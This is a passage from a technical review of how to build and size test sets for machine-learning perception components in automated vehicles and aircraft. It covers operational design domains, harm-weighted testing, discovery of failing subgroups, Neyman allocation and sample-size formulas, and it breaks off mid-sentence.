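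In their first example, a network that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of them in test data without snow. When the researchers added artificial snow to the images, it missed 32.6%. The second example is a network that marks railway tracks in images. Its test set contained 712 of 714 required pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the labels did not include fog, so this coverage did not reveal the network's weakness in fog. With artificial fog, the network's score for overlap with the correct areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

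Sahu and Carlan do not expect testing to find everything, so they add a monitor that blocks unfamiliar inputs while the system is in use. Among the snowy images that the monitor let through, the network missed 7.9% of the stop signs. A car with such a monitor still needs to respond safely when the monitor blocks an image.

These experiments show that the method finds difficult inputs, but not that those inputs are likely or dangerous. For another measure, the researchers generated images that produced patterns of network activity absent from the original test, and the network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in them. That miss rate matters for safety only if a camera could record similar images, and Sahu and Carlan ask engineers to check whether artificial defects can occur within the ODD. They altered existing images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones. Real snow can cover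 part of a sign as well as fill the air, so a team with access to a test road would do better to photograph signs in real snow.

### From a safety target to a required miss rate

Hazard lists and defect searches help testers decide what to test, but not how well the component must perform. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the required performance from the harm that a failure could cause. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system uses a network to detect the sign in images from a forward-facing camera.

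The permitted failure rate depends on the consequence of the failure. The pilots look out for signs themselves and the system is an additional protection, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. Aviation guidance permits minor failures with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The safety assessment uses a *fault tree*, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole, to divide this probability among the system's parts. It allows the machine-learning component to miss a sign with a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, the assessment halves this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

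*The braking distance sets the number of images.* The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign. The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of 12 images.

*The target then limits the miss rate per image.* Let m be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. The component fails if it misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If the images are independent, the probability of this is

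P(failure) = sum over k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, at which the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can thus meet a much stricter target for the warning.

*The margin determines the size of the test.* The measured miss rate should be within 0.012 of the true one, which is half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. Pai accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of a larger error. Under a standard statistical bound, the test needs at least ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393, independent items.

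The derivation assumes that the 12 images are independent, but Pai acknowledges that they are not, since they show the same sign within seconds. This dependence can greatly increase the component's failure rate. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, the miss rate per image rises by at most about 0.1 percentage points, but the component fails on at least one approach in 1,000, five times the permitted rate.

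Pai replies that he uses the formula only to set the requirement, and that engineers must verify that it is met on realistic, dependent images. This means testing complete approaches to a sign. To show with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs, a team would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

Pai also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in view resembles the sign. He leaves out false detections and concedes that this makes the present requirements too optimistic. The results also depend on how the failure rate is calculated. An earlier assessment of the same system, which Pai corrects, allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image with five detections required. By his formula, that component would fail about 4 times in 10,000, twice the limit. Finally, harm determines how reliable the network must be, but Pai still requires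 test data that represent the operating environment, so the test still needs a target distribution.

### A difficult test set and the failure rate

A test set chosen for difficulty, like one for debug testing, does not measure the failure rate in use. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) illustrates how hard such results are to interpret. Hüger, of the car software company CARIAD, gave each risky condition a weight that increases with the severity of a failure, exposure to the condition, the danger that people will rely on the system too much, and the condition's difficulty for the detector. He scored each of 1,000 street images by adding the weights of its conditions, then compared the 200 highest-scoring images with 200 random ones.

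In 98.5% of the selected images and 34.0% of the random ones, the detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risky condition. Most of that difference follows from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 images, 634 met none of the listed conditions, so they could not count as critical failures however many pedestrians the detector missed. About 73 of the 200 random images should have met a condition, and 68 counted as failures, so nearly every random image that could count as a failure did, as in the selected group.

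The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the selected images, at 87.3% compared with 95.5%. A likely reason is that the detector helped to select those images. Conditions such as "small pedestrian" came from its own detections, so an image in which it found nobody could not score for them. Hüger warns that such labels may share the detector's blind spots and that his discovery rate is not an unbiased measure of general performance.

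Selection also cannot supply situations that nobody recorded. Only two of the 1,000 images showed night scenes, and although the method chose both, they made up just 1% of the selected set. A team that considers night dangerous has to record more night scenes.

### Incomplete lists and disputed weights

A hazard analysis covers only the hazards people think of. Zendel and colleagues do not consider their catalogue final, and it grew by more than 500 entries between 2015 and 2019. A mirrored test set can contain hazards that nobody listed. If an unlisted condition affects 0.1% of pedestrians, a random sample of 12,000 pedestrians includes about 12 who are affected, while a set built only from the list may include none.

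The weights are also debatable. In the four-cell example, a wet road lengthens the braking distance by day too, so a failure on a rainy day could reasonably count 2 instead of 1. That would lower the share of harm on rainy nights from 59% to 54%. With the other weights at their original values, the share would be 42% if a failure on a rainy night counted 2 instead of 4, and 74% if it counted 8.

Published measures of danger also differ. *EPSM* (2025) treats a pedestrian as fully critical within about 5 to 6 metres. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists alternatives based on the time to a collision, or on how much an error changes the car's planned path. A person 4 metres from a parked shuttle is critical under the distance rule but in no danger when measured by time to collision. Hüger gave glare and blur low weights partly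 because they were rare in his 1,000 images, so the available data influenced his judgment about danger.

These objections are weaker if the weights only guide data collection. A team that overrates rainy nights will record more of them than it needed, which wastes money but does not distort the failure rate measured there. Selecting items by their results does distort it. Suppose the true miss rate on rainy nights is 15%, and the team tests ten batches of 100 pedestrians but keeps only the five with the most misses. Chance alone would raise the average rate in those batches to nearly 18%. The filter in the third step of Sahu and Carlan's method can have this effect. The filter is useful for finding defects, but a team that wants to measure a rate should choose the conditions in advance and keep every item it collects under them.

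The shuttle team can report these results separately, as with items added for coverage. Suppose the detector misses 4.5% of the 12,000 pedestrians in the mirrored set and 25% of another 400 people who are partly hidden by vehicles on rainy nights. Pooling the two sets would give a failure rate of 5.2%, which describes neither situation and would rise as the team added more hidden people. The separate 25% figure shows engineers where to improve the detector and may be reason enough not to run the shuttle on rainy nights.

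Hüger recommends stating alongside the results which dangerous conditions have too little data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser-based object detection, checks a performance target separately under each triggering condition. Where there are too few independent recordings, the formal result is "not determined". The team can then collect more recordings or ask the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle to redistribute the permitted failures. Even a clear failure to meet the target does not prove that the vehicle is dangerous, because tracking, other sensors and path planning may still prevent an accident.

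## The view that attributes chosen by people miss what matters to the model

Mirroring operation, covering combinations and concentrating on harm all depend on a list of attributes that people wrote. People describe a street by its weather, light and road type, but a pedestrian detector receives numbers from a camera, about 6 million for one colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Training determines which patterns in those numbers affect the detector's output. Two images can therefore belong to the same cell and still be very different inputs to the detector.

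The attribute "rain", for example, covers both a car with a clean camera lens and a car with a drop of water in the middle of its lens. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a single drop on the lens can incapacitate a camera, however high its resolution. A drop matters much less to a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. In the measurements of *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), a thermal camera kept about 90% of its response behind a large drop of about 6 millimetres.

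If such differences determine whether a detector works, a test set can meet its whole specification and still leave out the conditions in which the detector fails.

### False confidence in a human description

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid warn that relying too much on a human description of the operating domain leads to false confidence. They explain that conventional equipment has two safeguards that an autonomous system based on machine learning lacks. A simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves the range the parts were designed for, and the human operator understands the conditions in much the same way as the designers did.

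The first example is a picture of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. An ODD that lists weather, roads and traffic gives a tester little reason to photograph painted walls. The other example is the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The software had repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian and lost the information about the person's path. This case supports the argument less well, because people can easily name "a person pushing a bicycle" and add it to a list.

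Ryan and McDermid expect a more detailed ODD, more edge cases and more training data to close only a few more gaps, possibly at a disproportionate cost. They propose that engineers design the component using the human description of the domain, then examine the trained model to find out where it works. Safety engineers should analyse the gaps between the domain people described and the one in which the model works. The team should retrain the model only if a gap is dangerous and no other part of the system can handle it more effectively.

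The paper contains no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible the proposal is. Engineers would have to translate the model's internal calculations into something close to real-world conditions, or the result would be useless in a safety analysis.

### The distribution of attributes and the distribution of sensor data

Abrecht and colleagues express the same mismatch as a difference between two distributions. The *ODD distribution* describes how often properties of the world occur, such as weather, road features and kinds of road user. The *sensor data distribution* describes how often a particular sensor produces each possible input, and it depends on the ODD distribution. For the shuttle's camera, the relation is:

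P(image) = sum over all cells of P(cell) × P(image, given the cell and the camera)

A target distribution such as the DENSO table specifies only the first factor, for example 10% for rainy nights. A team can match it exactly and still collect the wrong images within each cell. Two sensors on one car have the same ODD distribution but different sensor data distributions. An ageing sensor, a new camera or a change in image processing also alters the second factor but not the first.

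Nobody can write down the second factor in full. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so an ODD can only be a coarse description. In their view, it should guide data collection, which should then capture unspecified details by chance. This works better with recordings from many real situations than with a test track or computer-generated images.

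Random recordings from the shuttle's normal service are a partial answer to Ryan and McDermid, because they would show drops on the lens about as often as the drops occur in use, whether or not anyone had listed them.

### Drops and glare on a rainy night

Water can degrade camera images in several ways. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) explains that drops on the lens can blur parts of the image, and that light scattered back at night can cause veiling glare, a haze that reduces clarity. Drops at night also reflect artificial light. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) reports that software designed to remove drops from daytime images did not work well on night drops because of these reflections. Wet asphalt also reflects headlights.

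Suppose the shuttle team recorded its rainy nights on special drives and wiped the lens before each one. In service, the shuttle runs for hours between cleanings. All the numbers in the table are invented:

| Lens | Glare from the asphalt | Share of pedestrians in the test | Share in use | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Clear | Yes | 40% | 20% | 10% |
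| Drops | No | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Drops | Yes | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate on rainy nights | | 12% | 22% | |

The detector misses 12% of pedestrians in the test, as in the earlier calculation for this cell, but 22% in use. It passes the test although its miss rate in use exceeds the 15% limit. Correcting the share of rainy nights would not help, because the error lies inside the cell.

Glare occurs equally often in the test and in use, so the lens accounts for the whole difference. The detector misses 7% of pedestrians through a clear lens and 32% through drops. If d is the share of pedestrians it encounters with drops on the lens, the miss rate in the cell is:

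7% + 25% × d

The cell therefore has no single failure rate until the team knows d, and it violates the uniformity hypothesis that Wiesbrock relies on. The detector meets its limit only if d is at most 32%. Without a record of the lens's state, the team cannot notice that d was 20% in the test and is 60% in use.

### Deriving the operating conditions from recorded data

One alternative to a list written by experts is to calculate the permitted conditions from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, present such a method, developed at the German Aerospace Center. Experts can often state the range of each parameter, but they have difficulty describing how the parameters depend on each other. The method treats every record as a point with one coordinate for each parameter and works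 as follows:

1. Separate the records known to lie outside the permitted conditions from the rest. Set some of the permitted records aside for the last step.
2. Merge permitted records that are closer together than the recording equipment can resolve, so that a state recorded a thousand times counts once.
3. Place a bell-shaped "hill" on each remaining record. At the record itself its height is 1, and it falls towards 0 with distance. Hills are wide where records lie close together and narrow around an isolated record.
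4. Combine the hills into one value for every possible condition.
5. Check this value at each record known to lie outside. If it is too high, narrow the hill that contributes most, and repeat until all of them are below a chosen limit.
6. Choose a threshold with the records set aside in the first step. Conditions whose value reaches the threshold belong to the ODD.

The height of the hill on record i at a condition x, and the combined value of N hills, are:

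αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × sum over k of (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Here k indexes the parameters, and w is the width of the hill in each one. If two hills have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some condition and all others are negligible there, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the team has set aside 999 records and accepts wrongly excluding 10% of permitted conditions, it sets the threshold at the 100th-lowest value among those records. A further record from the same source then has at most a 10% probability of falling below the threshold.

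Christensen and colleagues compared the result with the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records. The hull includes combinations that never occurred if they lie between others that did. In a test with data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the researchers excluded the region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull contained 54.7% of the test points from that region. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given other points from the region as examples of what to exclude.

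The main experiments used two collision-avoidance systems whose permitted conditions were already known. One advises pilots to climb or descend, the other to turn. With thresholds set as in the example, the results were:

| System | Records | Accepted conditions that were truly permitted | Permitted conditions that the method accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 622,110 | over 99% | 59% |
| Horizontal | 385,925 | over 99% | 46% |

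The method rarely included a condition it should have left out, but it rejected about half of the permitted conditions because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the known ODD. The method probably covers less than half of the ODD as a whole, because half the test points were small variations of recorded points, which are easier to recognise.

The choice of threshold matters more as parameters are added. In an artificial example with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. With thresholds set from held-out records, it excluded at least 93.6% of such points in every artificial case tested this way, including one with five parameters.

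A more basic limitation of the method is that people still choose the parameters and the calculation never runs the model under test. It can reveal that certain speeds and altitudes do not occur together, but not that drops on the lens matter if nobody recorded them. People also have to interpret its numbers. In the horizontal system, for example, directions of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but the distance calculation treats them as far apart.

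### Searching for groups of inputs on which a model fails

Another method starts from the model's errors. The team runs the model on labelled data and looks for groups of similar inputs with a high failure rate, called *error slices*. The idea became prominent in medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups of patients that the labels did not distinguish.

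Many methods look for these groups among a network's *features*, the intermediate numbers it calculates from an input. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) explains mathematically why this can work. If a network misclassifies one subgroup of a class more often than another, a larger share of that subgroup lies on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. The two subgroups must then be at least partly separable, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier they are to separate.

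*VISLIX* (2025) adapts the technique to object detectors. The software calculates features for each object and its wider surroundings, compresses them to ten numbers and groups objects with similar numbers. For a car detector, one group showed an airport and another showed motorcycles, but a person had to look at the images to recognise this. *HiBug2* (2025) explains that early methods generally needed human experts or a captioning model to describe the groups they found. It instead generates descriptive tags for the images first, then searches for combinations of tags with many errors.

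Tags are poor at describing relations between objects, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, therefore uses whole phrases. A language model proposes conditions that might make a task difficult, first from general knowledge and then from descriptions of sample images. Another model, which processes images and text, scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. The software keeps a condition if the error rate rises with the score. For example, it rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent, but kept large rubbish containers that look like trucks.

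To test the method, the researchers ran four object detectors on more than 12,000 images and had three experts define 21 failing groups from the errors. Annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to these groups and to similar ones for a task that outlines objects. The main measure, Precision@10, takes the ten objects that best fit a discovered group and counts how many belong to the matching group defined by the experts:

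| Method | Precision@10 |
|---|---|
| Clusters of features, adapted from image classification | 0.28 |
| Combinations of tags, *HiBug2* | 0.63 |
| Phrases, Zhang and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Phrases from general knowledge only | 0.62 |
| Phrases from the sample images only | 0.21 |

Clusters did poorly partly because the adaptation counted a whole image as a failure if the detector made one error in it. The last two rows show that general knowledge about what makes objects hard to recognise gave much better results than patterns in the images alone, though the images also helped. This suggests that people can anticipate many of the conditions that affect a detector's performance.

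However, the benchmark cannot settle that question. It includes only groups that experts had recognised and named, and the researchers replaced all other errors with correct answers. A method would therefore not score any higher for finding a real weakness that nobody had named.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a discovered group can be useful. Retraining a detector on images of bicycles raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 out of 100. When they gave extra weight to images with a bicycle partly hidden by a person, it rose to 33.6.

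### Gaps in the data, groups without names and retraining

Operating conditions derived from records have the same gaps as the records. If the shuttle team derived its conditions from its own test drives, those conditions would exclude whatever the drivers had avoided. The data would then fit the specification perfectly, which recreates the problem of the random split. Unsafe conditions in the data would also remain in the derived ODD, as Christensen and colleagues note, because the method shows where records exist and not where operation is safe.

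A search for failing groups depends on the data in the same way. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm that their model was weak on cars heavily hidden by trees because they had too few examples.

Some groups have no meaning that anyone can act on. A shuttle operator can keep the vehicle in the depot when it rains, but cannot follow a rule to keep it there when "the input belongs to cluster 7". Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, add that developers cannot tell which new images to collect if they don't know what unites a group. The paper's method searches only among attributes from an ODD, so every result has a name, but it cannot find an attribute missing from the ODD. Phrases allow a wider search, but they too can describe only what can be put into words.

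Retraining a model produces new features, so groups based on those features also change. The 1,200 pedestrians on rainy nights test every version of the detector on the same condition, but a test set for cluster 7 may mean nothing for the next version. Ryan and McDermid concede that a substantial change in a model's actual domain would force engineers to revise the safety measures around it, including the design. Even if the model doesn't change, the result can depend on the search itself. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) proposes averaging over several random seeds for a more robust estimate. Some methods also need to be given a number of groups, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a statistical score to choose one between 2 and 20 for them.

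The attributes people list can also affect how well a model performs. The 2021 survey on adverse weather cites an experiment in which an object detector's miss rate rose by up to 40% at night or in fog. The evidence supports the claim that people's lists are incomplete, but not that a team could do without them.

### Adding what the model reveals to a human specification

Data-driven methods are most useful for checking and extending a specification. A team can compare the ODD written by experts with the region calculated from records. Parts of the ODD without records show where to collect more data. Records outside the ODD, such as those of the cargo aircraft that take off faster than Mach 0.4, may reveal a missing requirement. Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support experts in this way, not to replace them.

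For the shuttle, searching the pedestrians missed on rainy nights might produce a group of images with smeared lights. Someone looks at them and recognises that drops on the lens caused the smearing. Identifying the cause turns a group tied to one version of the detector into an attribute that any later version will also encounter.

The team should then test the suspicion on new images, because a search through thousands of groups will find some with a high failure rate by chance. *HiBug2* produced 3,666 groups in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. If none of them had a real effect and the team tested each at the usual 5% level, about 183 would look significant.

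The team then has to record the attribute. *Raindrops on Windshield* (Soboleva and Shipitko, 2021) provides 8,190 images, 3,390 of them with drops, and an algorithm that detects drops in video. For glare, Hüger used the share of very bright pixels together with high contrast. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses models that process both images and text to describe driving scenes by attributes from ISO 34503 and some additional concepts. With such models, a team may be able to relabel an old collection when its list of attributes grows.

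Automatic labels contain errors, which make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 80% of the images labelled "drops" really have drops, and 95% of those labelled "clear" are clear. In the example above, the detector would appear to miss 27% of pedestrians with drops and 8.25% without. Gannamaneni and colleagues give a correction. Let a and b be the shares of correct labels for "drops" and "clear", and u and v the miss rates measured for them:

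miss rate with drops = (b × u − (1 − a) × v) / (a + b − 1)

This gives (0.95 × 27% − 0.2 × 8.25%) / 0.75 = 32%, the true rate. The formula assumes that the detector's errors do not depend on the labelling errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold, and it could easily fail here because the labelling software may miss small drops, which probably also disturb the detector less.

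The team can now split the rainy-night cell into "lens clear" and "lens with drops", measure how often each occurs in service and test both. It may also find a better remedy than improving the detector. If a cleaning nozzle reduced the share of pedestrians encountered with drops on the lens from 60% to 20%, the miss rate on rainy nights would fall from 22% to 12% without retraining.

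## Whether the test set itself must have operational proportions

The views described so far disagree partly because they treat two choices as one. A team has to decide how many test items to collect in each cell, and how much each cell's result should count in the overall figure. The two need not match. Suppose the shuttle team collects 2,500 pedestrians for each of the four cells. If it simply counts the failures, it gets the 6.5% calculated earlier for equal amounts of data. It can also multiply each cell's failure rate by that cell's share of operation, which statisticians call *reweighting*:

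40% × 2% + 30% × 4% + 20% × 5% + 10% × 15% = 4.5%

This is the rate in use, although the test set looks nothing like operation.

Wiesbrock accepts this point. He notes that his two testers, who used opposite mixtures of dogs and cats, could both have arrived at 90.7% by weighting their results with the German ratio. Their estimates would have been less precise, however, than one from a test set in that ratio. The *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 1.6 percentage points for the first tester and 1.3 for the second, compared with 0.9 for a test set of 429 dogs and 571 cats. The first tester's is the largest because the success rate for dogs, which has a weight of three-sevenths in the result, is measured on only 100 dogs.

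### The COCO and PETA experiments

Wiesbrock and Großmann ran two experiments in 2024 that Wiesbrock still cites in favour of mirrored data. In the first, they tested an object detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They described the photographs using a simple ontology of people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories. They compared test sets chosen for pairwise, 3-wise and 4-wise coverage with random samples of the same size. The stricter the coverage requirement, the less the test set resembled the original data. They concluded that n-wise testing will never reproduce the quality figures a developer reports.

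The second experiment used PETA, a set of pedestrian images with labels for each person's attributes. A network classified these attributes with an accuracy of about 0.955 according to its developer, and the researchers selected images in five ways:

- evenly across the combinations of attributes
- with each attribute as frequent as in PETA, ignoring dependencies between attributes
- at random from PETA
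- with the frequency of each attribute estimated from web statistics and the researchers' own experience
- with those estimates and the dependencies between attributes as well

The even selection gave an accuracy clearly different from 0.955. Selections that matched the frequency of each attribute came much closer, and it made little difference whether the frequencies came from PETA or from the estimates. Adding the dependencies brought the accuracy closer still.

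Both experiments show that the composition of a test set can change its result a great deal. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, the companion paper, draw the same conclusion. But Wiesbrock and Großmann did not reweight the even samples, so the experiments compare mirrored data with a calculation that nobody needs to use. (Reweighting would not always have been possible. A pairwise test set for a large grid leaves most cells empty.)

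The reference value also favours selections that resemble PETA, because the images came from the training data and 0.955 is the developer's figure for data of that kind. A selection that matched real streets better than PETA does could have given a result that differed from the reference value and still been the better test. Wiesbrock and Großmann describe the result as agreement with the developer's statements when the data are identical.

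### The precision of a weighted estimate

Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the numbers of test items in the cells, and f̂₁, f̂₂ and so on the failure rates observed in them. The weighted estimate and its variance are:

R̂ = sum of pᵢ f̂ᵢ

Var(R̂) = sum of pᵢ² fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) / nᵢ

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Both formulas assume that the shares p are correct and that the items in each cell are independent random draws from that cell in operation. The numbers nᵢ affect only the variance, so any allocation with at least one item per cell gives the right answer on average, and the best allocation is the one with the smallest variance.

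Statisticians have known the best one since Jerzy Neyman's work of 1934. In *Neyman allocation*, the number of items is proportional to the cell's share times the standard deviation of its results:

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ))

A cell deserves more items if it is large or if its results are hard to predict. When a detector almost never fails in a cell, a few items are enough to establish this roughly, and more would add little to the overall estimate. For 10,000 items in the running example, the formulas give:

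| Allocation | Fine day | Fine night | Rainy day | Rainy night | Standard error, overall | Standard error, rainy nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.204 points | 1.13 points |
| Even | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.198 points | 0.71 points |
| Neyman | 2,885 | 3,029 | 2,246 | 1,840 | 0.194 points | 0.83 points |

The choice of allocation hardly matters for the overall rate. A proportional test set would need about 11,050 items to be as precise as 10,000 under Neyman allocation. The choice matters much more if the team also wants to know how the detector performs on rainy nights. The last column shows that the even set measures this as precisely as a proportional set of 25,000 items.

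Wiesbrock and Großmann also recommend Neyman allocation, but their paper prints the rule without the square root. In this example, that version assigns 3,064 items to rainy nights instead of 1,840. Substituting it into the variance formula gives exactly the variance of proportional allocation, whatever the failure rates are. A team that followed the printed rule would get a valid estimate, but not the gain in precision that Neyman allocation is meant to provide.

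The even set does well here because the four cells don't differ much in size. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) simulated a test with five cells whose shares range from 50% down to 1% and whose error rates rise from 2% to 35%. For the same precision, even allocation needed 36% to 49% more items than the optimum. By the formula above, proportional allocation would need only about 14% more than the optimum. Even allocation is an inefficient way to measure the average in this case because it puts a fifth of the items in a cell that makes up 1% of operation.

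Costs and consequences change the optimum. If an item in one cell costs c times as much as elsewhere, Morikawa and colleagues divide that cell's allocation weight by √c. For example, if rainy-night pedestrians cost four times as much to record because the crew has to wait for rain, their share of the optimal test set falls from 18% to 10%, which happens to be their share of operation.

If the team wants to estimate expected harm instead of the failure rate, each cell's weight in the allocation rule also includes the harm per failure. With the weights used earlier (1 for failures by day, 2 on fine nights and 4 on rainy nights), the best test set contains about 40% rainy nights. The advice to concentrate data where failures do most harm therefore follows from the same statistics as the advice to mirror operation, and which applies depends on the quantity the team wants to estimate.

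### Choosing an allocation before the failure rates are known

Neyman allocation requires knowing the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest estimating them from a first random selection, but a small pilot like this can be badly misleading. If the true failure rate in a cell is 2% and the pilot contains two items from it, there is a 96% chance that neither fails. If neither does, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the cell receives no further items.

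In the simulation by Morikawa and colleagues, a two-stage procedure that relied on its pilot sample needed between 4 and 38 times as many items as the optimum. On real data from a classifier of online comments, the optimal rule allocated 703 of 2,000 labels to the fifth of the comments on which the classifier was least confident, while a method based on its latest variance estimates allocated 1,506 to them.

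One remedy, used by Wiesbrock and Großmann, is never to let a cell's estimated failure rate fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of items tested in the cell. Ten items without a failure then give an estimate of about 9%. Morikawa and colleagues choose items one at a time and draw a plausible variance for each cell at random, so that sampling from a cell doesn't stop too early. Their method stayed within about 15% of the optimum. They also advise a minimum quota for every cell, because a rule that optimises one average may select very few items from a small group that matters for safety.

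Proportional allocation needs none of this. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) recommends it as the default for image classifiers. Up to rounding, proportional allocation is never less precise than an ordinary random sample of the same size, whereas Neyman allocation can be less precise than random sampling if the standard deviations used are wrong.

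They sorted images into ten groups by how likely the classifier was to be right, as predicted by the classifier itself or by a stronger model. This saved no labels on one data set, but gave the same precision with about a tenth of the labels on another. The gain depends on how well the groups separate successes from failures, and groups based on weather and light may do this poorly. In the running example, an ordinary random sample of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.207 points, compared with 0.204 for a proportional one.

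*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) found that the advantage of groups based on a model's confidence drops drastically when the model fits the operational data badly, which is when such a test is necessary.

A team can also look for failures and measure the failure rate in the same test. According to *DeepSample* (2024), earlier researchers observed that merely imitating operation wastes labelling effort when a network is accurate, because the network gets most of the labelled items right. The method in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) therefore samples many likely failures from operational data and still estimates the network's accuracy in use.

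For example, suppose the shuttle has recorded 100,000 images and software marks 10,000 as suspicious. The team labels a random 5,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 90,000, and finds 900 failures in the first group and 9 in the second. The failure rate among the labelled images is 15%. But each labelled suspicious image represents 2 recorded images and each of the others represents 90, so the estimated rate for all the recordings is (900 × 2 + 9 × 90) / 100,000, or 2.6%. Keeping only the batches with the worst results would distort the rate, but this method doesn't, because the team fixed every image's chance of selection before it knew whether the detector had failed.

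### How many items are enough

Whether the test set needs operational proportions depends on what the team wants to establish. Wiesbrock gives n ≥ (z/d)² p̂ as the number of test items needed to measure a failure rate p̂ to within d, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of 4.5% to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 10,800 items.

The simplest way to show that a failure rate is below a limit is a test that allows no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, a component would pass n independent items with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. Passing 2,995 items without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

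If the requirement applies to rainy nights alone, all 2,995 items must be rainy nights. A test set with operational proportions needs about 29,950 items to include that many. A set divided evenly among the four cells meets the same requirement in every cell with 11,980. This is the clearest case against operational proportions, because 90% of the proportional set comes from the other three cells and provides no evidence about rainy nights.

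A test without failures is short but also rejects many good components. A detector that fails once in 2,000 items is twice as good as required, yet it would pass with a probability of only 22%. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both kinds of error:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest permitted failure rate and p is the lower rate the team expects. α is the risk of rejecting a component whose rate is p, and β is the risk of accepting one whose rate is p₀. Each z is the standard normal value for the corresponding risk, which is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ at 1 in 1,000, p at half of that and both risks at 5%, the test needs about 31,500 items and allows about 22 failures. That is ten times as many items as the test that allows no failures. The additional items mainly benefit the developer by reducing the risk that a good component is rejected,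 since the risk of accepting a component at the limit is 5% in both tests.

The formula can also be used to check a published sample size. Wiesbrock and Großmann consider a component with a claimed failure rate of 5%, a tolerance of half a percentage point, α = 0.2 and a power of 0.8 (β = 0.2). They report a sample size of 9,326 tests, taken from a statistics textbook, with at most 513 failures. With the same settings, the formula gives about 5,600 tests to distinguish 5% from 5.5%, or about 5,100 to distinguish it from 4.5%. A two-sided test, which also detects rates that are too low, would need about 8,900, so the published number may be based on a different kind of test.

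The limit of 513 failures is the larger problem. It equals 5.5% of 9,326, so a component that really fails 5.5% of the time would pass about half the time, when the stated power implies that it should pass only a fifth of the time. For 5,634 tests, a limit of about 295 failures would match the settings. In either version, a one-in-five risk of accepting such a component is far too high for a pedestrian detector.

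### Items that are not independent

All these numbers count independent items, and video frames are not independent. Let m be the number of frames per clip and ρ the correlation between the results of two frames from the same clip, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if a clip's frames all succeed or all fail. The variance then grows by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

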